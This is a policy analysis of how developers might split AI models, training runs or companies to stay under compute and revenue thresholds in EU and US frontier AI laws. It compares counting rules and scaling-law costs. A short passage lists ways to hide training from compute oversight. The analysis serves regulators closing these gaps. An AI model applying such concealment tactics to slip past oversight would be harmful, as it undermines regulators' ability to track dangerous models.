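# Rules Against Splitting AI Models to Stay Below Regulatory Thresholds

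## Thresholds in AI law and what it means to split a model

Several laws on artificial intelligence apply only to models or developers above a certain size. Most of these laws define size by the amount of computation used to train a model, and some also use the developer's revenue. Splitting means dividing a model, a training run, a set of capabilities or a company so that each part stays below a threshold that the whole would exceed. A developer may split for ordinary engineering reasons or to escape the law, and legislators have to decide whether the parts should count as one.

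The two thresholds that matter most at present are in the European Union's AI Act and a California law. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) (Article 51, current text published by the EU's AI Act Service Desk). The same article lets the European Commission designate other models that it judges equally capable. Developers of models above the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and *The strongest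 AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal proposals in early December. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set an earlier federal threshold in 2023, also at 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order.

Legislators who want to regulate dangerous models need a way to identify them. Testing every model for dangerous abilities would be slow and expensive, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that different evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model. Training compute is easier to use because developers can estimate it before training starts, and cloud providers can check it without seeing the customer's code or data. Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold mostly leaves out small companies and universities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that 10^25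 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. They therefore want regulators to use a threshold only as an initial filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

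### Estimating training compute

During training, a computer runs a model on large amounts of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, not the number performed per second. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 a week by Heim and Koessler's calculation. One such chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU's threshold. Developers reach it in months by running tens of thousands of chips at once.

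The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways of making the estimate. One starts from the model itself. For large language models of the standard design,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 has a simple origin. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. The Commission's own example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

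6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. For example, an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours, on chips that have a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second and ran at half that speed, used about 10^23 operations.

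Neither method is exact. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the difficulty of estimating compute for more complex architectures. The Commission accepts a margin of 30%, so a developer who reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25 and be over the threshold. People also disagree about what belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities, because later fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the compute. Yet they accept that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. The EU includes fine-tuning in the total.

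### Four models behind one router

Suppose a developer can use 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP for training. It could train one large model, say with 1 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Instead, it trains four specialists from scratch with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, which is enough for 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. One is strongest at programming, another at biology, and so on. The developer sells them as a single product that looks like one assistant to the customer. Software called a router sends each request to the most suitable model or divides a task among several.

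The split works in California because each specialist reaches only 60% of the 10^26 threshold, while the single large model would have been well over it. It fails in the EU, where each specialist is at six times the 10^25 threshold and the developer must give notice of four models instead of one. With the same compute budget, the developer would need at least 24 models to get under the EU threshold, but only three to get under California's.

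The European half of that answer depends on the specialists still being general-purpose models. The European Commission excludes models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, however much text or speech they generate. A truly narrow specialist might fit that exception, but a programming model that also drafts contracts and explains history hardly would.

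### Model, system and developer

The example contains four models, one system and one developer, and the result depends on which of them the law measures. Heim and Koessler note that there is no common distinction between a model and a system. They use "model" to mean the parameters and source code. They use "system" to mean everything beyond those, including the interface that customers use and any calls to other models, so the router is part of the system.

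Both compute thresholds apply to individual models. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, describes the relevant chapter of the EU law as a set of rules for general-purpose models with and without systemic risk. A threshold for systems would have to cover the combined compute of every model behind the router, so the four specialists would total 2.4 × 10^26 and exceed both thresholds.

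A law can also set a threshold based on the developer's size, but SB 53 applies one only to companies that already qualify as frontier developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these are developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. The law separately defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. The company with the four specialists could earn billions and still remain outside the law, because it has no frontier model.

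The Commission concedes that some development techniques make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. For example, a developer can merge the parameters of two models, or use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. The Commission interprets "model" broadly, so that successive stages of development do not count as separate models.

### Three kinds of splitting

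A developer can split a training run by training a model partway with one cloud provider, then moving the parameters to another and continuing there. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, regard this as the most straightforward method because it changes the logistics but almost none of the technical work. The developer can also train at several sites at once, each with a copy of the model, and regularly exchange updates between them. This used to require very fast connections. Newer methods need about 500 times less communication, though the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used small models of up to 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that splitting training across sites has become significantly more feasible, but leaves open how likely developers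 are to attempt it.

Either way, the product is one model with all its abilities and all its training compute. If the developer cut the 2.4 × 10^26 run into four stages, the stages would still add up to 2.4 × 10^26. This kind of splitting avoids a threshold only if compute is counted per job, per customer or per data centre.

**Dividing capability among models.** The four specialists are an example of this, and even honest accounting would not put any of them above 6 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is difficult to circumvent, because a developer who uses less of it gets a less capable model. That argument is sound for a single model, but it does not settle the case of a developer who uses the whole compute budget and divides it among several. Experiments would have to show how well those models perform together. The router also operates only after training has ended.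 *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen but denies that they govern anything a model does after training.

**Dividing the company.** A developer with $800 million in revenue could split into two companies with $400 million each. Or four companies could each train one specialist model and license it to a fifth, which runs the router. SB 53 partly addresses this by defining an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation). Companies that cooperate by contract, without such control, are not affiliates.

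*The Closing Window* (2026) states two conditions for training thresholds to be effective: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must remain harmless. Training across many small sites makes the first condition harder to meet. Specialist models put the second in doubt, because four models that are each harmless alone may be harmful when used together.

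### Design, avoidance and concealment

Most divided systems have nothing to do with regulation. Frontier models are needlessly expensive for easy questions, and Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Distributional AGI Safety* that businesses often choose cheaper models that are good enough. They expect this demand to produce many specialised models, with routers directing work among them. A developer could build the four specialists for this reason alone, without considering SB 53.

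It could also get there by reading SB 53 closely. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine how developers might stay under a threshold while following the letter of the law. In their example, a company has a model just below the threshold and wants a better one. Training it from scratch would cross the threshold, but putting the same effort into fine-tuning the old model may not, if the law doesn't count fine-tuning. They also estimate that reusing an existing model, for instance by distillation, can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A company could do all of this without making a false statement. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom they quote, objects that a threshold encourages providers to get under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

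An outside observer may not be able to tell whether a company split a model for design reasons or to avoid regulation, because both can produce the same four models behind the same router. The company will often want both a lower computing bill and a lighter legal burden, and may not know which one decided the matter.

Concealment is easier to tell apart because it involves hiding facts. A customer might open accounts under several identities, or add fake internet traffic to disguise training as public use of a model. Seferis and Fist also mention making the job look like a weather simulation, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that a customer could introduce noise into the pattern of chip use. A regulator needs ways to detect such conduct. Detection does little to stop open avoidance, because the developer in the example could publicly announce its four specialists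 and still fall outside SB 53.

### Where the concern came from

The term "structuring" comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers broke large sums into smaller ones to avoid the report. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, seem to have been the first to apply the term to AI. They wanted cloud companies to verify the identity of their largest customers, as banks do, and foresaw that a customer might break a big computing project into sub-projects below the reporting threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) applied the comparison with money laundering to training runs spread over several data centres or providers.

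The usual name for this practice is now "compute structuring". Seferis and Fist define it as splitting or modifying computing workloads to avoid regulation, and they think cloud providers could probably detect it. The definition is narrower than splitting because it includes a motive and concerns workloads, so it fits a training run in pieces much better than it fits four finished models or a family of companies.

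Separate models can be a worry even when nobody is trying to evade the rules. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler argued that very advanced capabilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services working together than from a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since developed this idea into a hypothesis about how general intelligence might first appear.

Other fields of law have long dealt with people who divide things to stay below a threshold. Banking law makes it an offence to break up a transaction in order to avoid a reporting requirement. Tax law applies to the substance of an arrangement rather than its form. Merger control rules count the turnover of linked companies together, whatever their reason for being separate.

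## What current AI laws already add together

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois add up most of the compute behind a single model, as would the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives. All but the AI Act also combine the revenue of companies under common control. None of the five adds up the compute of models that a developer trained separately and then used together, so a great deal depends on what counts as a single model. The same law can cover or exclude four specialist models behind a router depending on whether they were built from a common base model, trained on each other's output or merged into one set of parameters.

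### What the EU counts towards one model

The threshold in Article 51 applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in that total. The European Commission's guidelines give the details. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to treat them as binding.

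Neither the threshold nor the guidelines appear to have changed in 2026. The current text of Article 51 still has 10^25, and the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, which looks like an error in the year. The Commission can still change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not reopen the Act itself. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

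In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run. Anything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model, even after release. (The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) The provider must estimate the total training compute before the run begins and track it from then on. If a model starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a year of further training will take it past 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission.

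Under paragraphs 119 to 122, providers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. They must include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes compute for data they generated but discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

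This can be a large amount. At two operations per parameter for each token, the cost of having a specialist with 500 billion parameters write 1 trillion tokens of training data for another model is

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP

If the developer keeps only one token in ten, the specialist model has to generate 10 trillion tokens. That raises the compute to 10^25 FLOP, which equals the EU threshold before the other model has done any training. If the data are public, however, this compute doesn't count toward the total. The Commission excludes it because public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data, but a developer near the threshold could use the exception to lower its total by publishing a dataset.

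Providers may also leave out the compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, and training auxiliary models such as reward models, which score another model's answers during its training. The most important exclusion for splitting applies to distillation. A developer who trains a small model on a large model's private output has to count the compute used to produce that output, but not the compute used to train the large model.

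Under paragraph 121, however, a provider who merges several models by combining their parameters, or starts a new model from existing parameters, adds the compute that went into all of them. With a tenth of the budget in the earlier example, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, each of the four specialists uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP and is below the EU threshold. Averaging their parameters into a single model brings its total to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. If the developer instead keeps the four models separate and puts a router in front, each still has 6 × 10^24 FLOP and stays below the threshold.

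### Distilling one's own model

Paragraphs 23 and 122 give different results when a provider distils its own model. Suppose it trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses another 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data and distil the model into a small one. Under paragraph 23, the small model is a later stage of the large one and carries the same duties. Paragraph 122 excludes the parent's compute, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the small model's total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

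One way to reconcile them is to read paragraph 23 as covering which model is at issue and paragraph 122 as covering only how to count. If the small model is a later stage of the large one, it is then part of a model that already exceeds the threshold, and its own total no longer matters. The exclusion would mainly benefit companies that distil from somebody else's model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) similarly says that, for the Act's lower tier, smaller variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger ones they came from did. The same reasoning should apply to systemic risk, although the article does not say so.

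The words "whether or not" are a problem for this reading, because they extend the exclusion to a parent that is the same model. But taken literally, they would let a provider leave its own pre-training run out of the count once the model had served as its own teacher. That would conflict with the Commission's position that compute directly contributing to a model's parameter updates always counts. The drafters may only have wanted to prevent double counting.

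The case is harder if the provider never releases the large model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The provider could argue that the large model was just a tool for making the small one, so the small one is not part of any regulated model. But the Commission regards a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product for others, and a large model might qualify if the product would not exist without it. The Commission also dates a model's life from pre-training. The argument from paragraph 23 seems stronger, but that paragraph is a general statement in a document that does not bind a court, while the Act's exclusion is express. Four specialist models distilled from one unreleased large model could therefore count as either one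 large model or four small ones, depending on which reading is accepted.

### When another company continues the training

Dividing the work on one model among several companies makes little difference under EU rules as long as somebody is in charge. A company that pays a contractor to develop a model and then markets that model is the provider. If a consortium has a model developed, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission decides this case by case.

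A separate rule covers an independent company that further trains a finished model. The Commission considers the company the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. As an indicator, it looks at whether the extra training used more than a third of the original model's compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and otherwise a third of 10^23, the level at which the Commission starts to presume that a model is general-purpose.

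Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the unrelated company B modifies it using another 3.1 × 10^24. Because B used more than a third of A's compute, it becomes the provider of the modified model. B started from A's parameters, so it has to count A's compute too, and the total of 1.21 × 10^25 is over the threshold. If B uses only 2.9 × 10^24, the total of 1.19 × 10^25 is still over the threshold. But B does not become the provider, and A is responsible only for the original version at 9 × 10^24.

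This gap is narrow. With a single handover, the total cannot exceed about 1.33 × 10^25, and the Commission could still decide that B's change was significant because the one-third figure is only an indicator. The guidelines do not address a chain of companies that each add slightly less than a third. The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach the one-third mark and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking.

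### Designation below the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate models below 10^25 if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider failed to give notice.

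Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* mentions the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, training compute, and the types of input and output. The annex also includes benchmark results, the number of users, and the tools a model can access. Tools may be the most useful criterion in a case of splitting. If one specialist model can call on the other three, the Commission could treat those three as its tools and judge the model by what it can do with them.

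Even so, the Commission would have to designate one or more of the four models individually, because Article 51 provides for designating a model, not a combination. It would also have to show that each model it designated was equivalent to the most advanced models, a standard that, according to the guidelines, rises as capabilities increase. Four ordinary models that are powerful only in combination would be hard to designate on this basis. The guidelines explain the procedure but name no model designated under it, so it is unclear how readily the Commission would use the power in such a case.

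The definitions in the American state laws have no equivalent. A foundation model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, whatever it can do.

### The American rule on earlier models

The three states use the same language to count compute. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), a model's total starts with its first training run. It also takes in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The amended version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this rule. All three acts define a foundation model as one trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

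New York's governor signed the RAISE Act amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, and the insurance publisher IRMI says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same date for Illinois, though many duties there begin only in 2028. California's governor vetoed the state's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower.

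The reference to a preceding model stops developers from avoiding the threshold by training in stages, because the count for each stage includes the compute used in earlier ones. It also changes the result for the four specialists if they share a base. Suppose the developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, makes four copies and trains each copy in its specialty with another 4 × 10^25. The total is still 2.4 × 10^26, but each specialist counts as 1.2 × 10^26, so all four are frontier models. If the developer had trained each specialist from scratch with 6 × 10^25, none of them would be frontier models.

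A careful developer could adjust the proportions:

| | Base | Added to each copy | Counted for each specialist | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | none | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Large shared base | 8 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| Smaller shared base | 5.3 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 9.9 × 10^25 | 2.37 × 10^26 |

With the smaller base, every specialist stays just below the 10^26 threshold and has 65% more training behind it than a specialist trained from scratch. The state laws count the base in full for each copy but never add the copies together, so a developer who wants to stay below the threshold is better off building specialists on a shared base than training each one from scratch.

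The EU's rule is probably stricter here. If everything a provider develops from one pre-training run counts as the same model, the four copies should share one total. At a tenth of the scale, that total would be 2.37 × 10^25, while the American method would give each copy 9.9 × 10^24. This is an inference from paragraph 23, because the guidelines contain no example with parallel copies.

The American definitions do not mention synthetic data or merging. It is unclear whether "training" includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. A regulator could call averaging four models a material modification, but the singular phrase "a preceding foundation model" fits that case badly. If a developer trains a small model from scratch on a larger model's output, the small model's compute count seems to start at zero, since the developer has not modified an existing model.

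The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as first passed, covered frontier models and any model distilled from one if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, even if that model was far below 10^26. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The amendment repealed both provisions, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a revenue test replaced the spending test. Even before the repeal, the distillation clause would not have covered the four specialists, because none of them was distilled from a frontier model.

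### Who counts as the developer

The state laws combine affiliates only when applying the $500 million revenue limit, not when adding up compute. The limit applies to a frontier developer "together with its affiliates", so two companies under common control with revenue of $400 million each are above it. Independent companies of that size are not, though if they train frontier models they still have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents.

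This could matter if two companies train a model one after the other. Suppose company A trains it with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and hands it to company B, which adds another 8 × 10^25. The total is 1.6 × 10^26, so the model looks like a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold, and neither company has used that much. Read literally, the definition would leave the model without a frontier developer, even if A and B belonged to the same group. The state could argue that whoever planned the whole project "initiated the training", another phrase in the definition, and intended to use all of the compute.

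New York's law defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", and the engrossed text of the Illinois bill has the same phrase. The list of definitions in California's SB 53 has no similar phrase. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scope of the California and New York laws as identical, apart from a few additional qualifiers in New York, but this difference could be decisive for a relay. If A and B follow a common plan, New York could treat them as one developer that has used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It might also add the revenue of companies that cooperate by contract and are not affiliates.

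However, treating companies that act in concert as one developer does not combine their models. In the last section's example, four companies each train a specialist and a fifth runs the router. New York might well decide that the five are a single person, but that person would still have four models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each, none of them a frontier model. If the fifth company acts alone, the law is even less likely to cover it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers.

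The EU reaches the same result in a different way. Each of the four companies is the provider of its own model, and the fifth may be the provider of an AI system, which carries separate duties. If the four have clearly excluded the European market, the fifth becomes the provider of all four models, but each model's compute is still counted separately.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925) is Representative Obernolte's proposal for federal oversight of frontier AI. Its text of 22 July 2026 uses the same threshold as the states and most of their counting rule. The count includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

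The change from "material" to "substantial" causes a small problem. Elsewhere, the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters. That definition makes little sense for a model still below the threshold. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count anyway because the bill names them, but a developer might dispute whether merging counts.

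The House bill's definition of an affiliate also has a flaw. California's definition covers control "directly or indirectly", but the bill's covers only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the bill would include a subsidiary's own subsidiaries as affiliates of the parent company, but not the subsidiary itself. This is almost certainly unintended and would be easy to correct.

The bill adds up more for each developer than the state laws do. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation for any AI, so all the money a company spent on four separate specialist models would count. But as in California, only a company that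 has trained or started to train a frontier model can be a large frontier developer, so a company could spend $20 billion on four specialist models, none of them a frontier model, and not be one.

The definitions and the provisions on thresholds contain no rule against evasion and no power to designate a smaller model. They allow an official in the Commerce Department to raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if groups of models below 10^26 turned out to be dangerous. The official must aim to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest.

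### Could a router and its models be one model?

One could argue that the California and New York laws already cover the four specialists. Both define an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A router with four specialists behind it is an engineered system, and it turns a customer's request into an answer. If the whole product is one model, it was trained with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer must comply.

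The rest of the wording makes this argument hard to sustain. The compute rule refers to "the original training run", in the singular, but the four specialists had four separate runs. The definition of deployment includes making a frontier model available for "combination with other software", which implies that the model is a component and that software such as a router is separate from it. The argument is even weaker in Illinois, where the text does not define an AI model as a system. A court might accept the argument to prevent an obvious evasion, but a developer could fairly object that legislators had never told it to add up separate training runs.

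California's legislators foresaw that their threshold might prove too high. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, could one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". They considered these weaker models individually and did not mention groups of them.

The table lists the counting rules and shows how they apply to the original example of four specialists, each trained from scratch with 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

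| Law | What goes into a model's total | What stays out | Who counts together | Result for the four specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Pre-training, the provider's later development, private synthetic data, merged or inherited parameters | Parent model in distillation, public synthetic data, auxiliary models, evaluations, failed experiments, separately trained models | The provider and those working on its behalf | All four exceed 10^25 individually; at a tenth of the size, none would |
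| California SB 53 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Separately trained models; silent on synthetic data, merging and distillation | Affiliates, for revenue only | No frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California; the amendment removed an earlier distillation clause | Affiliates, for revenue only; persons acting in concert may be one developer | No frontier model |
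| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as New York | No frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other substantial modifications | Same as California | Affiliates, for revenue and AI spending | No frontier model |

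## How much capability survives a split

Each of the four specialists has a quarter of the training compute the single large model would have had. Scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much worse each specialist is at predicting text as a result. The loss in useful ability is harder to estimate, because the developer can recover some of it by reusing earlier models, combining the specialists or letting them compute for longer.

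### The scaling-law cost

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, its average error when predicting the next token, from the size of the model and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 language models for a 2022 study that also produced a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

P is again the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The other two terms are the reducible loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best number of parameters for a given amount of compute C, which grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)). With that choice, both terms shrink at the same rate:

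reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The original Chinchilla values for α and β give an exponent of 0.155. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected values give 0.178. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fixes the exponent at 1/6 (0.167) and still fits seven points from the Chinchilla data almost perfectly. All three values come from the same experiments, so they are not independent evidence for one another.

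A model with a quarter of the compute therefore has 24–28% more reducible loss (a factor of 4^0.155 to 4^0.178). The table shows the same calculation for other ways of dividing 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Its total loss figures use the corrected formula and 40 tokens per parameter, as in the example.

| Number of models | Compute for each | Extra reducible loss | Extra total loss | Delay at 2.5-fold progress a year |
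|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 × 10^25 | 19–22% | 0.6% | 14 months |
| 4 | 6 × 10^25 | 24–28% | 0.8% | 18 months |
| 25 | 9.6 × 10^24 | 65–77% | 2.2% | 42 months |

Total loss hardly changes because, at this scale, training cannot remove nearly all of it. Confusing total loss with its reducible part can lead to large errors. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They calculate that 14.4% more compute lowers test loss by 2%, which is enough to be statistically detectable. However, they apply an exponent of 0.15 to the whole loss, and that exponent describes only the reducible part. With the exponent applied correctly, a model the size of Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) would need about five times the compute to lower its total loss by 2%.

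The last column of the table converts the loss into a delay, since better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model with a quarter of the compute could match today's large model in about 18 months. The paper also cites a critic who thinks the total gain may be about ten times smaller, which would make the delay two years. If efficiency has instead quadrupled every year since 2023, the delay is 12 months.

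A developer that never goes above 6 × 10^25 could thus reach the large model's current ability in a year or two without crossing the 10^26 threshold. It would still trail a competitor that used the same methods in a larger run. It might also gain less from new methods than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the past gains to two changes that help more at larger scale, and can account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. But their experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way.

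Extrapolation is a problem for scaling laws generally. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs and looked for formulas that fitted each set at least as well as the standard formula. When they extended these formulas to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Yet Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes an openly released research model, reports a forecast that predicted the loss of a run 300 times larger to within 0.2%.

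These results are compatible because loss changes slowly with compute. At the scale of the example, a 0.2% error in total loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in compute. Comparing a model with one four times larger is safer than extrapolating 300-fold. But the ranges in the table are probably still too narrow, because the runs behind the Chinchilla formula were thousands of times smaller than 2.4 × 10^26.

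### Reusing earlier training

Training one model in stages loses almost no capability, but the laws already add together the compute used in every stage. To stay below a threshold, the developer has to get more capability out of less compute.

One way to split training is model expansion, in which a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training, so the larger model starts with what the smaller one has learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves 20–76% of the compute needed to reach a given performance. The range comes from several papers, most of which tested small language models such as BERT-Base and GPT-2 Medium and found savings of 22–60%. The 76% figure comes from an image model. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were run for other purposes.

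If expansion saved half the compute, a specialist with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like a model trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26. With a 76% saving, it would match the large model in the example. The developer of a large model could also use expansion and stay just as far ahead, so the saving matters mainly because the legal threshold is fixed.

Pistillo and Villalobos's figure of up to about tenfold for reusing models, including through distillation, rests on mixed evidence:

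- Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than the model it learned from, while DistilBERT is only 40% smaller.
- MiniMA used 50 times less compute than its teacher, a version of Llama 2.
- In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, reusing an earlier program saved 10 to 15 times the compute when the aim was to match it, but only two to five times when the aim was to surpass it.

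Some of these figures compare the sizes of two models rather than the compute they need to perform equally well. Pistillo and Villalobos convert size to compute by assuming that a model ten times smaller needs about ten times less compute. But their own chart of distilled language models shows a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5, which seems a safer figure for planning.

Distillation also requires a strong teacher model, and the estimate doesn't include training one. The developer could train the large model itself and distil four specialists from it, but in California, training the large model makes the company a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. Otherwise, the developer needs access to another company's model.

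A developer also cannot simply multiply the savings from different techniques. Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements and measured an efficiency gain of 7.9 times, although the individual gains multiplied to 21.7. They tested changes to a model's design and training procedure, not distillation or expansion, but their result is a reason to doubt that a tenfold saving and a fourfold saving would combine into a fortyfold one.

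### Merging specialists and routing between them

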